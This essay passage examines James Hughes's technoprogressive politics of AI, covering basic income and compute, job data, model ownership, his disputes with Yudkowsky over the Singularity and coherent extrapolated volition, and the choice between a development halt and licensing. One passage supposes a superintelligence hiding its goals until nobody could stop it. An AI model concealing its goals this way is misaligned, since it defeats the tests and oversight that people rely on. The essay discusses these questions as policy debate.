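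A trillion tokens a year is about 32,000 every second, far more than anyone could read. Most people would therefore sell much of their share, and the price would fall if everyone sold at once. Cash is a better way to help people pay the rent, but basic compute would guarantee that a student or a small union could use the same model as a corporation. Equal access is closer to Hughes's purpose, though the company running the model would still set its rules.

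Accelerationists would like much of this program. Hughes lists AGI, reversing aging and exploring space among the "moonshots" governments could support. He agrees with Ezra Klein and other "abundance Democrats" that progressives must build as well as regulate, and cites California's struggle to build high-speed rail as a warning. In May 2026 the IEET recommended an essay in Jacobin by Holly Buck, who argues that the left should democratize AI instead of fighting new data centers. The institute wanted campaigners to demand green, modern energy infrastructure.

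Hughes therefore disagrees with Andreessen less about speed than about who should direct the work and who should benefit. His support for a government moonshot to build AGI is hard to reconcile with the global pause in its development that David Wood, an IEET board member, wants.

### Is AI removing jobs?

A basic income is most urgent if machines leave many people without work. In his 2007 talk, Hughes cited the writer Marshall Brain's estimate of 50% unemployment by 2050, and a forecast of 60% by 2030 that he attributed to the National Academy of Sciences. He called the 2030 forecast "way too optimistic", because he looked forward to a life of leisure, and joked that humans would start destroying the robots first.

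With 2030 four years away, the measured effects are much smaller. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI can't explain the whole decline.

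These findings don't support the 2014 Declaration's claim that technology is destroying more jobs than it creates. They can't rule out large losses later, because employers take time to reorganize and AI is improving quickly. If companies stopped hiring beginners before they dismissed anyone, we would expect to see a gap among the young first. For now, technoprogressives have better evidence for helping young workers than for preparing for the end of work.

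### What would a dividend pay?

Some industry leaders now favor sharing the gains from AI. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, summarizing a Washington Post article, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for public relief that might include a basic income, while Altman now prefers "collective ownership" of aspects of AI. However, the size of the gains poses a difficulty.

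For example, Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a net income of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. If the American public had a 20% claim on that profit, it would receive about $13 billion, or about $38 for each of some 340 million residents. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost $3,000 per person over the same period. Even if the government took the entire profit, each resident would get only about $192.

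Other AI companies would add to the fund, and profits may grow. But a 20% claim on profits would cover the basic income only if those profits reached about $5 trillion every quarter, or 78 times what Nvidia earned. If Andreessen is right that innovators capture just 2% of the value they create, governments would have to raise most of the money by taxing the incomes and spending of everyone who gains from AI. Hughes favors more progressive taxation and told Orban that he was not necessarily for a tax on robots. He also said that whether AI would bring dramatic growth was an open question. A dividend from AI companies could start his "small but growing" income, but it could not yet replace anyone's wages.

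### Who should own the models?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has warned that too much government power over individuals could lead to a totalitarian state. Tech Policy Press responds that he overlooks the power of the companies that control computing capacity and asks the public to trust them to share it. Hughes also distrusts the companies, but his account of American politics makes Zuckerberg's warning hard to dismiss. Hughes proposed public ownership in an essay about resisting fascism, and a federally owned model would have belonged to the government he wanted to resist. Officials could use the model to watch their critics or deny them access to it.

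Private ownership offers limited protection from government interference, since the Trump administration has already blocked a frontier model that it did not own. The effect of a public stake depends on the powers that come with it. A sovereign wealth fund, a policy the IEET welcomes, could hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public, but the companies would keep control. A utility regulator could make a company serve everyone on equal terms, and courts could enforce the same rule against officials who wanted to exclude an opponent. Full state ownership would let a government decide how to train the model, and so influence what it tells millions of citizens.

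For anyone who fears authoritarian government as much as Hughes does, a fund and a utility regulator are safer than direct public ownership at the national level. Direct ownership would be less dangerous if it were spread across many separate public bodies. Matteo McDermant, who hosts a program that the IEET supports, has discussed cities' experiments with controlling their own data and planned a talk on municipal digital democracy. Few cities could afford to train a leading model, but a city could run an open model on its own servers, and residents who disliked the results could vote out the council.

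## Why do technoprogressives distrust the rationalist approach to AI safety?

Hughes has more in common with people who fear AI than with those who want to race ahead. The most influential of those who fear it is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky and the rationalist movement that grew around his writing gave priority to the danger of a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours. For years their remedy was "Friendly AI", a superintelligence with goals that would be good for humanity.

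Hughes accepted much of this when he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2007. He said AGI was likely and probably very dangerous, since it might magnify the malice or stupidity of the people controlling it, or form intentions contrary to ours. He called Friendly AI "a good project", but he didn't expect the friendliness to last, because a machine that can rewrite itself can rewrite its motives. He expected machine minds to be deeply alien, and gave the example of his family's gecko, which he had never felt he was communicating with in the ten years they had kept it. He also questioned whether we should build minds that must always put human interests before their own.

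Yudkowsky also worried about alien minds. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But Hughes distrusts the rationalists because he thinks they bring religious habits of thought to the subject, and that their solution would replace self-government with rule by a machine.

### The Singularity as a religious hope

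The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the term "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, which he posted to the extropians' email list on January 6, 2002, Hughes called it a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless technology enthusiasts. Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture, God will lift the faithful out of the world before its final sufferings. Hughes thought libertarians liked the Singularity because it would come without collective action, raise up the technological elite and probably wipe out everybody else.

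Yudkowsky (2002) replied within two hours in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*. He pointed out that people had told stories about winged angels long before the Wright brothers, and those stories did not stop airplanes from flying. He argued that believers in the Singularity offered technical arguments, which critics had to answer before attributing the belief to religious fervor. He also suggested that his work with colleagues at the Singularity Institute was already collective action, asking what Hughes thought they were doing there, "knitting sweaters?"

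Hughes conceded some points in his reply, writing that he wished he had paid more attention to Yudkowsky's work and admitting to millennial longings of his own. He distinguished believers who wait for the elect to be saved from those who work to build the Kingdom themselves, and put Yudkowsky in the second group. When he revised the essay in March 2002, Hughes added that belief in the Singularity, unlike other millenarian movements, rests on rational argument about measurable trends. But he kept the term "techno-Rapture" and the claim that no collective action was necessary, which Yudkowsky had already answered.

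Yudkowsky was right that resembling the Book of Revelation doesn't make Vinge's story false. If Vinge was wrong to expect a self-willed AI by 2023, the reason is the state of computing that year.

Hughes made a better argument in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defined millennialism as the expectation that the present world will perish and a perfect one will replace it. This time he asked how such beliefs distort people's judgment of risk, rather than trying to refute them. Some believers become too optimistic or too pessimistic. Some turn fatalist and conclude that nothing they do will matter, while others turn messianic and credit one person, group or project with a unique role in saving the world. In his 2007 talk he had mocked the messianic version as trust in "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab". Hughes argued that all these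 believers underestimate what people can achieve through politics.

He also thinks apocalyptic fear can do good. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems, and many analysts believe this work prevented serious failures. By contrast, Hughes thinks fear of bioterrorism after September 11, 2001, drew American attention away from the more likely danger of pandemic flu.

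But these biases are hard to diagnose from outside. Hughes concedes that great pessimism can be realistic, as it was during the Cuban missile crisis. We have to estimate a danger before we can tell whether someone is exaggerating it. Believers can therefore use his list of four biases to check their own thinking, but not to work out how dangerous AI is.

Newer research partly supports him. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports a study finding that the specific features of people's doomsday beliefs predict whether they want to prevent or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. If so, apocalyptic belief can lead to action as well as fatalism. Yudkowsky's beliefs led him to found an institute, but not to seek a political solution. In a second message to Hughes, *Re: Politics of Transhumanism, Singularitarianism and Nazis* (2002), he called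 human politics "a temporary means to a transhuman end". Hughes's second objection is to that attitude toward politics and doesn't depend on any comparison with religion.

### The case against an enlightened machine

Hughes set out this objection in his 2010 essay on liberal democracy and "technocratic absolutism". He begins with a disagreement among Enlightenment thinkers. John Stuart Mill argued that free people will generally pursue their own interests better than anyone else could. Others hoped for an enlightened despot who would understand people's needs better than they did. Voltaire, for example, said he would rather obey one lion than two hundred rats of his own species.

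Hughes's next premise is that transhumanists have inherited both traditions. His evidence is the World Transhumanist Association's surveys, in which a third of respondents would not rank liberal democracy first. The question's wording left open the possibility that people might devise better systems in the future, so respondents could affirm democracy and still hope for an improvement. But some of those who refused may have been undecided, and others may have been libertarians like Max More who wanted less government of any kind. The surveys are therefore evidence that some transhumanists doubt democracy, but not that they would support a machine ruler.

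Yudkowsky had written at length about cognitive biases and argued that a machine able to read and rewrite its own code could improve its thinking in ways a brain cannot. Hughes takes him to mean that people should give up governing themselves through rational debate and hand their affairs to such a machine as soon as they can. Michael Anissimov defended Yudkowsky's proposal. He argued that power corrupts humans because evolution shaped them to reward allies and punish enemies, and that an AI built without selfish motives could be immune to this corruption.

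A machine with this much authority would be what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. Bostrom thought it could suppress wars and arms races, and he accepted that it might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Hughes wants strong international institutions, so he has little reason to object to the republic, but he does object to the machine. He thinks Yudkowsky proposed one in his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

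Hughes concludes that CEV is another form of enlightened despotism. He compares it to Marxist-Leninist theory, in which the Party knows the workers' true interests and those who disagree suffer from "false consciousness". He would rather strengthen self-government with enhanced minds, helpful software and better communications. He admits that faith in democracy was hard to sustain in 2010, after climate negotiations had collapsed and American health reform had stalled, and that he would be tempted by a despot if he saw no other way forward.

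### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky explains his idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred's decision is box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition" because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. Under CEV, an AI would work out the volition of everyone alive on much harder questions by estimating what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted or were too hard to predict.

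Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should consider how strong and settled a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also suggested that the AI should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. He was already revising these rules as he wrote.

Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting point. The AI would work out what arrangement humanity wanted, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. If people's extrapolated wishes were against the project, the AI would shut down. The programmers could switch the AI off before the final launch, but they would have no right to steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He expected direct voting to take over once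 people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

Hughes mentions none of these safeguards, and he cuts a quotation short. He reports correctly that Yudkowsky called it silly and dangerous to argue with your own extrapolated volition. But in the next paragraph Yudkowsky writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it, which a loyal Leninist could not have said about the Party. Yudkowsky says he must make his own decisions so that he can someday "grow up and vote".

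Hughes also quotes Yudkowsky's claim, in a 2008 chapter on AI risk, that "majoritarian strategies" take enormous effort and that it is vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change. Yudkowsky was sorting plans by how many people had to cooperate. A majoritarian plan needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments, while a local plan needs only enough talent and money for a particular task. He granted that some majoritarian movements had succeeded and that global political change was not impossible. He was comparing ways to prevent a catastrophe and did not discuss in that passage who should govern afterward.

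Even so, the safeguards in CEV don't meet Hughes's main concern. The programmers would choose the starting rules, the Last Judge if there was one, and the moment of launch, after which they could no longer intervene. Nobody else would vote on any of it. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting rules because he didn't think he was wise enough, and he admitted that 80% of humanity might disenfranchise the other 20% as a result.

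Suppose the AI ended aging, Yudkowsky's own example of a background rule he would like to change, and a religious community objected. The AI might have calculated that its members would agree if they knew more, but they could not check this without becoming better informed themselves. They also could not examine the calculation, because Yudkowsky thought that even displaying the AI's reasoning would hurt humanity. Voters who lose an election can at least demand a recount and campaign for the next one.

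Yudkowsky recognized this danger when humans hold the power, and wrote that we should not believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He made an exception for the AI because he hoped to verify its design before launch. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give a very advanced AI such a complicated goal, and nobody has good grounds for that confidence today.

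### Can algorithms govern?

Hughes has since become more favorable to government by software. In the 2026 talk where he proposed basic compute, he argued that algorithmic governance is "more fixable than biased human institutions", according to the IEET newsletter. This sounds odd given that he objected in 2010 when Yudkowsky treated human bias as a reason to put a machine in charge.

The two positions are compatible as long as people can still correct the software. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that wrongly rejects many disabled applicants. Auditors can run a thousand old cases through it, find the faulty rule and change it for everyone at once, whereas changing the habits of a thousand prejudiced caseworkers might take years. A legislature could also scrap the program, which nobody could do to a CEV after its launch unless the AI judged that humanity wanted this. Hughes made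 a similar distinction in the talk when he said the question was "whether we will govern the algorithms".

But someone has to decide what counts as a fault, and that person works in one of the biased institutions that Hughes wants to improve. A government hostile to disabled claimants might see nothing to fix. The argument that software is easier to fix also works better for a simple program than for a large AI model, since developers can rarely trace a model's decision to a single rule and change it.

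### A halt or a license?

Yudkowsky has meanwhile turned to politics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argue that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would not kill us. They ask governments to agree on an international halt. Governments would monitor the most advanced AI chips and, as a last resort, use force against a data center that broke the agreement. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought political strategies on this scale were much harder than raising money. The plan doesn't require trust in a few brilliant programmers, because he no longer believes any team could build a safe superintelligence with present methods.

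The charge that rationalists neglect politics no longer fits Yudkowsky, the best-known of them. He and Hughes want some of the same inspection and enforcement measures, and Hughes told the Singularity Summit that in some situations it might be better to delay the Singularity than to die.

Suppose a company is about to train a model far more capable than any before it. Inspectors enforcing a halt would stop the training, while inspectors under Hughes's licensing scheme would ask how dangerous the model was likely to be and who would control it.

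The choice between licensing and a ban depends on whether anyone can answer the inspectors' questions. If the danger grows gradually and shows up in tests, licensing can work. But if a superintelligence could hide its goals until nobody could stop it, no test result would justify a license. The benefits Hughes fears losing under a ban would then matter little compared with the risk of extinction. An appeal to democracy can't settle the choice, because voters could choose either policy.

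Technoprogressives themselves disagree, with Wood favoring a pause and Hughes an AGI moonshot. The IEET's May 2026 newsletter recommended a forum Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. It also announced that Hughes and Nir Eisikovits would record an episode of their podcast, *Prosthetic Gods*, on AI and existential risk at a Long Now Boston event on May 30.

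Some researchers who study existential risk share Hughes's concern about who decides. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp ask their colleagues to be open about their moral and empirical assumptions, use a wider range of methods and democratize the field's judgments. Their advice applies to a halt to AI development as much as to Friendly AI, since a treaty based on a few experts' estimates would bind everyone else.

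### Critics who see a single camp

Some critics on the left think Hughes belongs with the people he criticizes. Dale Carrico (2009), a rhetorician and former IEET fellow, complained in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* that Hughes defended transhumanism by crediting it with support for a basic income, although only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists advocated one. Hughes was, in effect, selective about which transhumanists he counted as part of the movement, since he also disowned the apocalyptic "subculture" of Singularity believers.

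In Hughes's surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, which weakens Carrico's picture of a movement full of market libertarians. But the association had begun as an alternative to the libertarian extropians, and only 16% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive in 2007, so the surveys don't show that most transhumanists shared Hughes's program.

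The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, made a broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the interests of people in the far future.

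Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and inspire the race to build AGI. They think many of those who promote AGI and those who fear it share a dream of a machine that brings about utopia, and that this dream distracts from the harm AI companies already do. They want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

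Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh had answered an earlier version of this argument in their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They compared the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory because it merged movements with very different politics, and they defended the left's long tradition of futurism. In the 1920s, for example, the left-wing British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal imagined that people would choose their genetic traits and live in space in cyborg bodies.

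The connections Gebru and Torres describe are also real, since Bostrom co-founded the IEET. But a shared history can't prove that a technoprogressive policy is wrong, just as a resemblance to the Rapture couldn't prove that the Singularity was impossible. Hughes was on the other side of that argument in 2002. Gebru and Torres's point about testing is harder for him to answer. If engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, a regulator has no sound basis for licensing it.
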